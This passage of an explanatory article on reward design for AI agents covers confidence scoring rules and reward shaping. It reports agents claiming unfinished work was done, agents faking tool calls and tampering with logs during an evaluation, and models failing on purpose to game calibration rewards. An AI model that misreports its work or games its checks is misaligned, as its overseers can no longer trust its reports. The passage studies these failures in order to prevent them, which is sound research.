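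Challenging a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half the cases took under six minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If a designer could find hidden damage that reliably, the surcharge in the earlier example would fall from 6 to 0.3. But they warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to write claims that the detector misses, which would lower $m$ during training. They recommend scoring the report separately from the task, and penalising excessive hedging as well as overstatement, since an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by withdrawing every claim.

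### Does the reward cause it?

Smyth and colleagues suggest an explanation that matches the template example. On an easy job, the agent does the work and says so. As the job gets longer, the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes the same few tokens. If the graders used in training can't tell whether the work was finished, they may even score an honest report of partial work below a false report of complete work.

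Ryan Greenblatt makes a broader argument in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he had an agent set up new machines with an existing script. The script failed with error messages, but the agent told him the task was done. In larger projects, agents skipped the parts that were hard to get right and hard to check, then wrote long lists of what they had completed. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said immediately that they hadn't.

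Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking* and thinks it comes mainly from how AI companies grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. He adds that a length penalty, or the risk of running out of room, could have taught them to stop early. If so, a penalty on tokens and a grader that accepts the closing message without checking it act together, as in the first row of the template table.

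Others reply that inflated reporting looks more like a reflex than the pursuit of a goal. An agent trying to please whoever judges it would change its behaviour if it learned that the user dislikes inflated reports and will check them. These agents often acknowledge that the user dislikes such reports but still write them. A habit that was rewarded throughout training would persist like this, even where it no longer helps.

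The two sides partly agree. Both trace the behaviour to the reward, and Greenblatt himself attributes much of it, perhaps most of it, to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training. He doubts that the agents are deliberately optimising for anything. The two sides differ over how agents will behave when circumstances change. If overclaiming is a reflex, telling an agent that someone will read its log should make little difference. The warning should make the agent more honest if it is pursuing a good grade, but only where it expects the reader to catch a false claim.

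The evidence is mixed on whether agents overclaim out of habit or calculation. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This fits habit better, since the claim is much easier to expose when an agent has read so little. Greenblatt also found that written instructions to be thorough often failed. But he noticed that agents made excuses to AI reviewers and responded readily to a hint from a human, which suggests some sensitivity to who is checking.

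A clearer case of adaptation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their logs tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A fixed habit of writing "done" wouldn't produce this tampering. Agents may well overclaim by reflex in everyday work and adapt to the grader when they are being tested.

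None of these studies shows that the reward causes overclaiming. They observe finished models, whose makers don't publish all their graders, and a model could also overclaim because it imitates human reports or loses track of what it has done. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, grading one on its closing message alone and the other on both its closing message and the log.

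The closest evidence of this kind comes from OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Without a version of GPT-5.6 that didn't get the extra training, we can't say whether the training failed, helped only with impossible tasks, or kept the rate from being even higher.

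Checking every report in training might not be enough either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. One agent might learn to say what it believes, while another learns to say what an evaluator would judge to be true. Whenever the evaluator is right, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ later, on questions where the evaluator would be wrong.

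The theorem shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, so honesty may still be likely. The theorem also matters less for claims that a designer can keep checking against the log after training, such as an agent's claim that it opened a file.

### Making honesty pay is not the same as teaching it

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, directly trained agents to report unsafe tasks. The agents are very small neural networks, not language models, and they report on their team's tasks rather than their own individual work. The team earns a reward for each task it completes. Several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and penalizes those that kept silent about an unsafe task.

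Suppose one unsafe task is worth 1 to the team and has four witnesses, each of whom is fined 0.375 on average for staying silent. If all four stay silent, the team earns $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. If all four report, it earns 0, so the best policy is for everyone to report. But if only one reports, the team loses the task's reward and still incurs three fines, for a total of −1.125, so the first agent to report leaves the whole team worse off than if everyone had stayed silent.

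In general, let $k$ agents witness each task, and let them share one policy that stays silent with probability $p$, each agent making its own random choice. With $B$ the total value of the tasks and $D$ the total of the expected fines, the average reward is

$$J(p) = B\,p^k - D\,p$$

Reporting is best when $D > B$. But near $p = 1$ the slope is $kB - D$, so training pushes a silent team back towards silence unless $D > kB$. In the example, with $B = 1$, $D = 1.5$ and $k = 4$, the tipping point is at $p = 0.72$, and a team that is silent more often than that learns to always be silent.

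Casheekar and Tangirala first trained their teams without audits, which taught them to keep silent, then introduced fines high enough to make reporting the best policy. They counted a run as recovered if the team stopped over 99% of unsafe tasks and completed at least 90% of legitimate ones. With one network shared by all agents, none of 48 runs recovered. When the witnesses of each task were in separate networks, so that one could learn to report before the others, 9 of 48 runs recovered. When all the agents shared a network and a single random choice, so that they reported or kept silent together, all 48 recovered. At eight times the original audit budget, 44 runs recovered with separate networks and 35 with the shared network.

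An agent that reports on its own work is the case $k = 1$. Its reward is $(B-D)\,p$, which has the same slope at every $p$, so the trap affects only teams. A second obstacle remains, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. The silent networks reported so rarely that a typical batch of training episodes had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task. A coding agent that has learned to say "done" would have the same problem. If it admits a failure in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no admission, and GRPO has nothing to compare the false claims with, however large the extra penalty for hiding.

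One way round this is to make admissions more common before training starts, for example with a few demonstrations, as Li and Shi did for permitted commands. Casheekar and Tangirala similarly reset the silent networks so that they reported 5% of the time. On a larger set of games, separate networks recovered in 32 of 72 runs, compared with 19 without the reset. The shared network, which still had an incentive to stay silent from that starting point, went back to silence in all 72 runs.

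## Can honest confidence reports be rewarded without changing what the agent does?

When a designer can't check a claim, the agent has a reason to make whichever claim scores best. For the billing bug, though, the hidden tests give a result soon after the agent stops, and the designer can use it to score the closing message as well as the code. Suppose the message has to state the probability that the tests will pass. The designer can set the rewards so that an agent whose repairs pass 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by writing 70%, even though a single result can't prove that estimate wrong.

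A reward with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The most familiar one, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, subtracts the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent with a true chance $p$ that states $q$ loses on average

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the agent reports its true chance of success, so an honest report minimizes the penalty for any given $p$. The term $p(1-p)$ depends only on $p$, which the agent affects through its work and its choice of method. This term is smallest when the repair is certain to pass or certain to fail, so a penalty meant to make the report honest also affects effort and risk-taking.

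### The expected-reward curve

To see how far this problem extends, take any reward that depends on the stated probability and the test result. Let the agent earn $f(q)$ if the tests pass and $g(q)$ if they fail. With a true chance $p$, it earns on average

$$p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q)$$

For a fixed report $q$, the expected reward is a straight line in $p$. The agent does best with the report whose line is highest at its own $p$, and the reward it then expects is $G(p)$, the *expected-reward curve*. $G$ is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards, because at each $p$ it equals the highest of a set of straight lines.

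The slope of the curve is $f - g$ at the best report, which is how much more the agent earns from a pass than from a failure. The slope determines how much the agent gains by raising $p$ slightly, so it sets the incentive for effort.

The curvature sets the incentive for honesty. An agent that states $q$ when its chance is $p$ earns the height at $p$ of the line that touches the curve at $q$. Its loss from misreporting is the gap between the curve and that line:

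$$G(p) - G(q) - G'(q)(p-q) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,G''(q)\,(p-q)^2$$

If the slope is the same everywhere, the curve is a straight line, so the gap is zero and every report earns the same. The designer therefore can't give the agent both a constant incentive to raise $p$ and a strict incentive to report it honestly.

### Four rules compared

The table applies this to four rewards. The last two columns give the gain from raising the chance of a pass by 10 percentage points, first for a repair that will probably fail and then for one that will probably pass.

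| Reward | $G(p)$ | Slope | From 0.1 to 0.2 | From 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | $p$ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | $p^2$ | $2p$ | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Correctness plus the log score | $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | $1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 0, then $4(p-0.75)$ | 0, then 4 | 0 | 0.40 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with the second reward. This reward increases little when a poor repair improves and a lot when a good one does.

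The *log score* adds to the reward the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. It is also a proper scoring rule, but the expected reward for an honest agent falls as its chance of success $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.27. An agent with a 20% chance of success therefore does better by lowering that chance. Its best option is to fail on purpose and report a probability of zero, which earns 0, whereas trying and reporting 20% earns −0.30 on average.

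The last reward comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that language models guess because graders give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero, as nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined do. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, although their September 2025 version prints 2. An answer then earns on average

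$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only above the threshold. Below it, the agent does best to abstain and has no reason to improve an answer unless it can get past the threshold. Above it, the slope is $1/(1-t)$. The curve has a single bend, so the agent has a strict incentive to report truthfully only which side of the threshold it is on.

### How much the effort changes

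A designer can shrink the side effect by giving the Brier penalty a weight $w$:

$$G(p) = p - w\,p(1-p)$$

The slope then runs from $1-w$ when success is impossible to $1+w$ when it is certain, and misreporting the chance of success by $x$ lowers the expected reward by $w x^2$. With $w = 1$, overstating the chance by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.09. With $w = 0.1$, the slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1, but the same overstatement lowers the expected reward by only 0.009. That reduction is hard to detect in training when the test result alone moves the reward by about 1.

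When every attempt in a group has the same result, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of $w$, as it does with the size of a per-token penalty. Damani and colleagues left out this division, partly to help the model learn from extreme errors in confidence.

The next table applies these weights to the easy and hard jobs from the discussion of token prices. After $n$ thousand tokens, the chance of success is $1-0.5^n$ on the easy job and $1-0.95^n$ on the hard one.

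| Job and price per thousand tokens | Correctness alone | Brier penalty, $w = 0.1$ | Brier penalty, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 0.1 | 3,000 tokens, 88% | 3,000, 88% | 4,000, 94% |
| Hard, 0.01 | 32,000, 81% | 33,000, 82% | 43,000, 89% |
| Hard, 0.025 | 14,000, 51% | 14,000, 51% | none |

At full weight, the confidence reward makes the agent work longer on jobs where it can reach a high chance of success and abandon a job where it would otherwise have stopped at about a 50% chance. Even in the second row, an agent in training might never find the best policy. The first thousand tokens raise the chance of success from 0 to 5%, which adds only 0.0025 to the reward, while using those tokens subtracts 0.01. Small increases from a very low level of effort therefore reduce the total reward.

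A designer may have good reason to value certainty, so not every such change is a distortion. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues and averaged it over all thresholds between 0 and 1, which gives exactly correctness minus the Brier penalty. Each threshold adds one bend to the expected-reward curve, and together the bends form the smooth curve $p^2$.

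We can think of each threshold as a different user. Suppose a user gains 1 from a right answer but gives up $t$ to use any answer. The user relies on the answer only when $p > t$, and then gains $p - t$ on average. If $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, the average gain across all of them is $p^2/2$, the same curve at half the height. For these users, raising the chance from 10% to 20% is worth little, because few of them would use the answer either way. But if the company installs every repair regardless of the stated confidence, a repair is worth $p$ to it, and any curvature in the reward gives the agent the wrong incentive to work.

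Kalai and colleagues' own version, which states the threshold in the instructions, keeps the agent's effort tied to a stated purpose, but training with it may be harder. In preliminary runs, Wu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model a random threshold for each mathematics problem. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when told to answer everything. Wu and colleagues then had the model state a probability and applied the threshold afterwards.

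### Results the agent knows before it reports

So far, the agent's chance of success $p$ has stayed the same between choosing a method and reporting its confidence. Under correctness minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward with an honest report is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the method most likely to succeed also has the highest expected reward. This no longer holds if the agent learns something about the result before it reports.

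Suppose a hand edit passes the hidden tests 60% of the time, but the agent can't tell which times. A script passes only 40% of the time, but it either works or crashes in plain view, so the agent can always report 1 or 0 correctly. With $w = 1$, the hand edit earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the script earns 0.40, so the agent does best with the script. In general, if the agent's chance at the time of the report can take different values, its average reward is

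$$\text{overall success rate} \;-\; w \times \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

The agent thus loses reward for any uncertainty that remains when it reports. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the reward can favor the less successful of two methods only if their success rates differ by less than $w/4$. This limit is 25 percentage points at full weight ($w = 1$) and 2.5 at a weight of 0.1.

This preference differs from the preference for long shots that a floor on the reward creates. Two methods with the same chance of success earn the same if their results are equally unknown at the time of the report. The designer can remove the preference by asking for the probability before the work begins, but the report then leaves out everything the agent learns while working.

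The same curvature helps by giving the agent a reason to check its work. Suppose the agent has finished a repair with an 80% chance of passing, and running the full suite would reveal whether it passes, but too late to fix anything. If the reward depends only on correctness, the check adds nothing to it. With the Brier penalty at full weight, checking raises the average reward from 0.64 to 0.80, so the agent gains from running the suite if the reward lost to the extra tokens is less than 0.16. When Xiang and colleagues penalised length, checking was one of the behaviours that declined most. A confidence reward works against that decline, most strongly when the agent is close to 50% sure.

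Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, worked out which rule most encourages a forecaster to gather information. The forecaster starts with a known estimate and can choose to make an effort to refine it. They limit every score to between 0 and 1 and maximise the difference between the average score after the effort and the score without it. For a single quantity, the best curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the initial estimate.

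If the initial chance of a pass is 50%, the best rule is the V-shaped one, which asks the agent to predict pass or fail and gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Without a check, the agent scores 0.5 on average. A check that reveals the result raises this to 1, a gain of 0.5. Under the quadratic rule on the same scale (1 minus the Brier penalty), the gain is 0.25. The ratio between the two gains is larger for weak evidence. If a check only moves the agent's estimate to 40% or 60%, it raises the average score by 0.1 under the V-shaped rule and 0.01 under the quadratic rule.

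The quadratic rule can thus be far from the best one for a known starting estimate. Li and colleagues show that it comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule when the designer doesn't know the estimate in advance. The V-shaped rule also loses most of the information in the report, since an agent that is 60% sure earns the same whether it says 60% or 99%. And because the rule scores only the forecast, an agent that could lower its own chance of success would earn as much for a sure failure as for a sure success, so the designer would have to add a reward for correctness.

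Li and colleagues also consider a forecaster who reports on several things at once, such as a student who reviews another student's work under $n$ headings. Suppose that a careful reading settles each heading with probability $1/n$. If the teacher averages the scores across headings, the reward for careful reading shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the student instead chooses, after reading, which one heading to be scored on, the reward for effort doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. Similarly, averaging a confidence score over many files could leave an agent that reviews them with little reason to read any of them closely.

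### When there are more than two results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a company that asks an expert to recommend a project and forecast its outcome. The company pursues the recommended project and pays the expert based on the forecast and the actual outcome. It never learns how the other projects would have turned out.

Scoring such a forecast with the Brier rule alone can lead the expert to recommend a bad project because its outcome is easy to predict. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best project has $m$ equally likely outcomes, while a bad project always ends in the same bad outcome. On a version of the Brier score where a perfect forecast gets 1, an honest forecast gets 1 for the bad project and $1/m$ for the best one. With ten possible outcomes, the expert scores ten times as high by recommending the bad project.

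Paying for good outcomes as well provably can't fully solve this. If a rule never rewards the expert for recommending a worse project, it can strictly reward honesty about the project's expected value, but not about any other feature of the outcome, such as its variance or the probability of a particular result.

Suppose two projects have the same expected value. If the expert earned more for one of them, someone could make that project slightly worse and the expert would still recommend it over the other, which is now better. So the expert's average reward must be the same for every forecast with the same expected value. The expected-reward curve is then flat across those forecasts, so the expert loses no reward by misreporting one as another.

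When the only results are pass and fail, the theorem imposes no restriction, because the probability of success is also the expected value. But suppose the designer of the billing job distinguishes three results: a pass, worth 1; a harmless failure, worth 0; and a failure that corrupts files, worth −1. The agent has to state a probability for each. The natural extension of the Brier penalty is half the sum of the squared gaps between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. With two results, this equals the original penalty.

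| Choice | Pass | Harmless failure | Damage | Expected value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the repair | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The attempt is worth more to the designer, but the agent gets more reward by doing nothing, because it can then predict the result perfectly. A smaller weight limits the problem but doesn't remove it. With three results and a weight of $w$, the reward can rank two choices wrongly only if their expected values differ by less than $w/3$. So if the designer gives the agent a strict reason to be honest about the chance of damage, beyond what it implies for the expected value, the designer can't be sure that the agent will still choose the same method.

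Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe the rules that do preserve the recommendation. The expert's reward can be any convex function of the project's expected value whose slope is never negative. They compare such a rule to selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. In the pass/fail case, correctness minus the Brier penalty works out to

$$2q \times (\text{1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0}) - q^2$$

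An agent that states $q$ in effect pays $q^2$ for $2q$ shares, each worth 1 if the tests pass. The price rises steadily as the agent buys more, and the agent stops when the price equals its chance of success, so the number of shares reveals that chance. An agent with a 90% chance holds 1.8 shares, while one with a 10% chance holds only 0.2 and has little to gain from doing better. Methods keep the same ranking by expected value because no agent holds a negative number of shares, but the first agent's reward for effort is nine times the second's.

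Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proposed one way around the theorem in 2014. The company usually follows the advice but sometimes picks another project at random, and it divides each score by the probability of choosing that project. It can then reward honest forecasts for every project. For a coding agent, the designer would have to make the agent sometimes use a method it thinks is wrong, and the score for a method chosen once in a hundred jobs would be multiplied by 100.

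*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, a later paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, adds the cost of gathering information. The company doesn't know what the expert can find out or at what cost. It wants to limit its *regret*, the shortfall from what it would earn if it knew everything the expert knows and could direct the expert's work. With one expert, paying half of the proceeds limits worst-case regret better than any other rule. If the information is free, the company gives away half its value unnecessarily. If the information costs slightly more than half its value, the expert doesn't gather it, and the company misses out on a net gain of almost half its value.

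The form of the contract carries over to training, but the figure of one half doesn't, because a designer gives up nothing by handing out reward there. With a fixed share, each extra unit of profit adds the same amount of reward. The expert gets nothing for an accurate forecast, which Oesterheld and Conitzer list as a drawback. They also note that rewarding the exponential of profit instead would make the expert favour risky projects. A certain profit of 1 would earn a reward of about 2.7, while an even chance of 0 or 1.8, which is a lower profit on average, would earn an average reward of about 3.5.

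They add that only fixed shares elicit the best recommendation without sometimes making the expert prefer useless information to useful information. The coding agent can face the same choice. Suppose it has a 50% chance of passing and enough tokens left for one more step. Studying the bug would raise the chance to 60%, while running the suite would only reveal whether the present repair works. Studying the bug has the higher expected reward under correctness alone (0.6 against 0.5), but running the suite has the higher expected reward when the Brier penalty is applied at full weight (0.50 against 0.36).

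### What training on confidence did

Damani and colleagues call their method *RLCR*, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that under correctness minus the Brier penalty, a model earns most for any given answer by stating its true chance of being right, and that among honestly reported answers it earns most for the one most likely to be right. More generally, let a correct answer earn $\lambda$, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating $p$ when the answer is right and wrong. The second property holds if, for every $p$,

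$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda$$

which is the condition that the slope of $G$ is never negative. For the Brier penalty the difference is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1. For the log score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness is enough.

Damani and colleagues say that the calibration term doesn't reduce accuracy. This is true when the model is choosing between answers that are equally easy to produce, but the theorem doesn't cover how much work the model puts into finding a good answer.

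They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained a second set of models on 15,000 math problems. The table gives accuracy followed by *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

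| Training | HotpotQA | Six other question sets | Mathematics | Five other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
| Correctness alone, with a separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.33 |

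(The second and third columns belong to the models trained on HotpotQA, and the last two to those trained on mathematics.)

RLCR greatly improved the confidence reports. In this experiment and two others with different models, models trained with RLCR were slightly less accurate on their training tasks than models trained only for correctness. The difference was always less than one percentage point and could be due to chance. On other tasks, calibration improved much less. The model trained only for correctness nearly always stated a confidence of 85–100%, which made it look well calibrated on one set where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

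Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinary model to do this lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, and used 113 tokens per answer rather than the 249 it used with the analysis. The ordinary model used 92.

In a variant for mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This lowered calibration error to 0.08, but accuracy on other kinds of question fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

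These experiments hardly test the predicted effect on effort. The models answered questions with no penalty per token, and they could not take actions and observe the results before reporting. The results show that a model in that setting can learn to report its confidence honestly with little loss of accuracy, but a coding agent penalized for each token has more ways to respond to the same reward.

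### When failing on purpose pays

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from five options and must predict the next draw. The model could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score, it learned to do that nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause this problem, and accuracy was 59.5%.

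Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on ordinary question sets in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They let both $f$ and $g$ vary freely with the stated confidence and worked out when a model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Their conditions amount to $G$ being convex and starting with a slope of zero or more, which is similar to what Oesterheld and Conitzer found for experts.

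The experiments compared rewards that meet the conditions with rewards that don't. Doubling the Brier penalty gives $G(p) = p(2p-1)$, so an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate miss only if its chance of being correct is above 50%. With correctness plus the log score, that chance has to be above 64.8%. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with each reward. The first three columns use a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

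| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the BigMath results show that the incentive doesn't always produce this behaviour. Presumably the model has to happen to give a deliberately wrong answer before training can reinforce doing so, and on some problem sets it rarely does. Even with an accuracy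 of 32%, the model may also be nearly certain to solve many of the problems.

Tan and colleagues removed the problem with the log score by giving it a smaller weight. When they divided it by about 5.3, the slope of $G$ was positive for any chance above 1 in 203, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

Meeting the conditions didn't always preserve accuracy. One reward that meets them, a mixture of the Brier and log scores, gave 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when only correctness was rewarded. Under the mixed reward, the slope of $G$ is $-\ln(1-p)$, which at low values of $p$ is about half as steep as under the ordinary Brier reward, so the model may have had too little incentive to improve weak answers. The penalty for a confident error is also unlimited, which may have made training unstable. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no harm.

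Tan and colleagues' experiments also support the trade-off between a constant slope and honesty. Their *Overconfidence-1000* reward has an almost straight expected-reward curve, with a slope of 0.78 at a 10% chance and 1.17 at certainty, so it changes the incentive to work much less than the Brier reward does. But misreporting around 50% reduces the expected reward by only about a sixth as much as it does under the Brier reward. On BigMath, the model trained with *Overconfidence-1000* was only slightly less overconfident than the one trained for correctness alone, while the Brier reward produced a well-calibrated model.

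### Leaving the agent's own reward alone

A designer can also get a confidence estimate without putting it in the agent's reward. The last row of the RLCR table comes from a second language model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The first model was still rewarded only for correctness, so its expected-reward curve was the straight line $p$. This approach requires training and running a second large model.

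On mathematics, this classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR did. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it assigned the right one higher confidence 78% of the time, against 67% for RLCR. On HotpotQA, RLCR did slightly better, at 69% against 66%. RLCR also had lower calibration error on unfamiliar question sets, although for the models trained on mathematics, training the classifier to minimise the Brier penalty nearly closed the gap (0.27 for the classifier against 0.25 for RLCR).

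Wu and colleagues found another way to estimate confidence without affecting the reward. They report that the reward forecast from PPO's value network at the last token is a strong baseline.

Damani and colleagues also tried using a single model and limiting which tokens the confidence reward could affect. They took the model trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. When the updates applied to every token, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When the updates applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08. But the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so it had learned roughly how often it was right but not which answers to doubt.

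## Can reward shaping remove the trade-offs?

A reward that arrives only at the end gives the coding agent no guidance during a long job. Researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, for instance when the agent writes a test that reproduces the billing bug. They call this *reward shaping*, a term from behavioural psychology. In the narrow sense, shaping is extra reward that helps an agent learn without changing its goal. Many papers also use the word for any change to the reward, which would include length penalties and confidence rewards.

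The narrow kind of reward shaping seems to avoid the coupling problem. If a bonus can guide the agent without changing its goal, a designer could use it without worrying about side effects.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

A well-known early failure involved a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20–50 metres. Half of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, and the other half brought no penalty.

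A coding agent can do the same with tests. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.2 each time the agent writes a test, on top of the usual 1 for a bug fix that passes the hidden tests. An agent that writes and deletes the same test ten times gets 2, twice the reward for fixing the bug.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper from which the lecture takes its title, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that can express how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it gets the bonus

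$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the training already uses. Over an episode with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds a term that the next step subtracts. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't affect the state it starts in, so the bonus changes the average total of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and as Klassen points out, the result covers flawed policies too, so a nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal.

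In the coding example, let the potential be 0.2 while a test for the bug exists and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The agent gains 0.2 when it writes the test and loses 0.2 when it deletes it. If the test still exists when the episode ends, the agent loses the 0.2 at the final step.

| What the agent does | Hidden tests alone | With 0.2 for each test written | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
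| Fixes the bug, writes no test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes the bug, leaves one test | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Leaves one test, no fix | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Writes and deletes a test ten times, no fix | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column matches the first. The potential-based bonus gives the agent no reason to write large numbers of tests, and no lasting reason to write even one unless it helps the agent fix the bug.

### The converse and the conditions

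Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes a worse policy optimal. For example, if two routes lead from the same state to the same later state and one collects 0.1 more in bonuses, then without discounting the agent will take that route even in a task where the other is better by 0.05. To never create such a difference, the total bonus along a route must depend only on where the route starts and ends, which makes the bonus a difference of potentials. Other bonuses can still be safe in a particular environment, since a designer who knows it may be able to rule out the harmful cases.

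The theorem holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress or changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. It has stricter requirements for two other things.

One is the discount factor. If the designer adds a shaping reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ but training discounts by $\gamma$, the terms no longer cancel, and the remainder includes a small reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$ for each step the agent spends in state $s$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that waits for 50 steps at a potential of 0.8 gains about 0.32. If its attempt will fail anyway, it gets more reward by waiting than by stopping.

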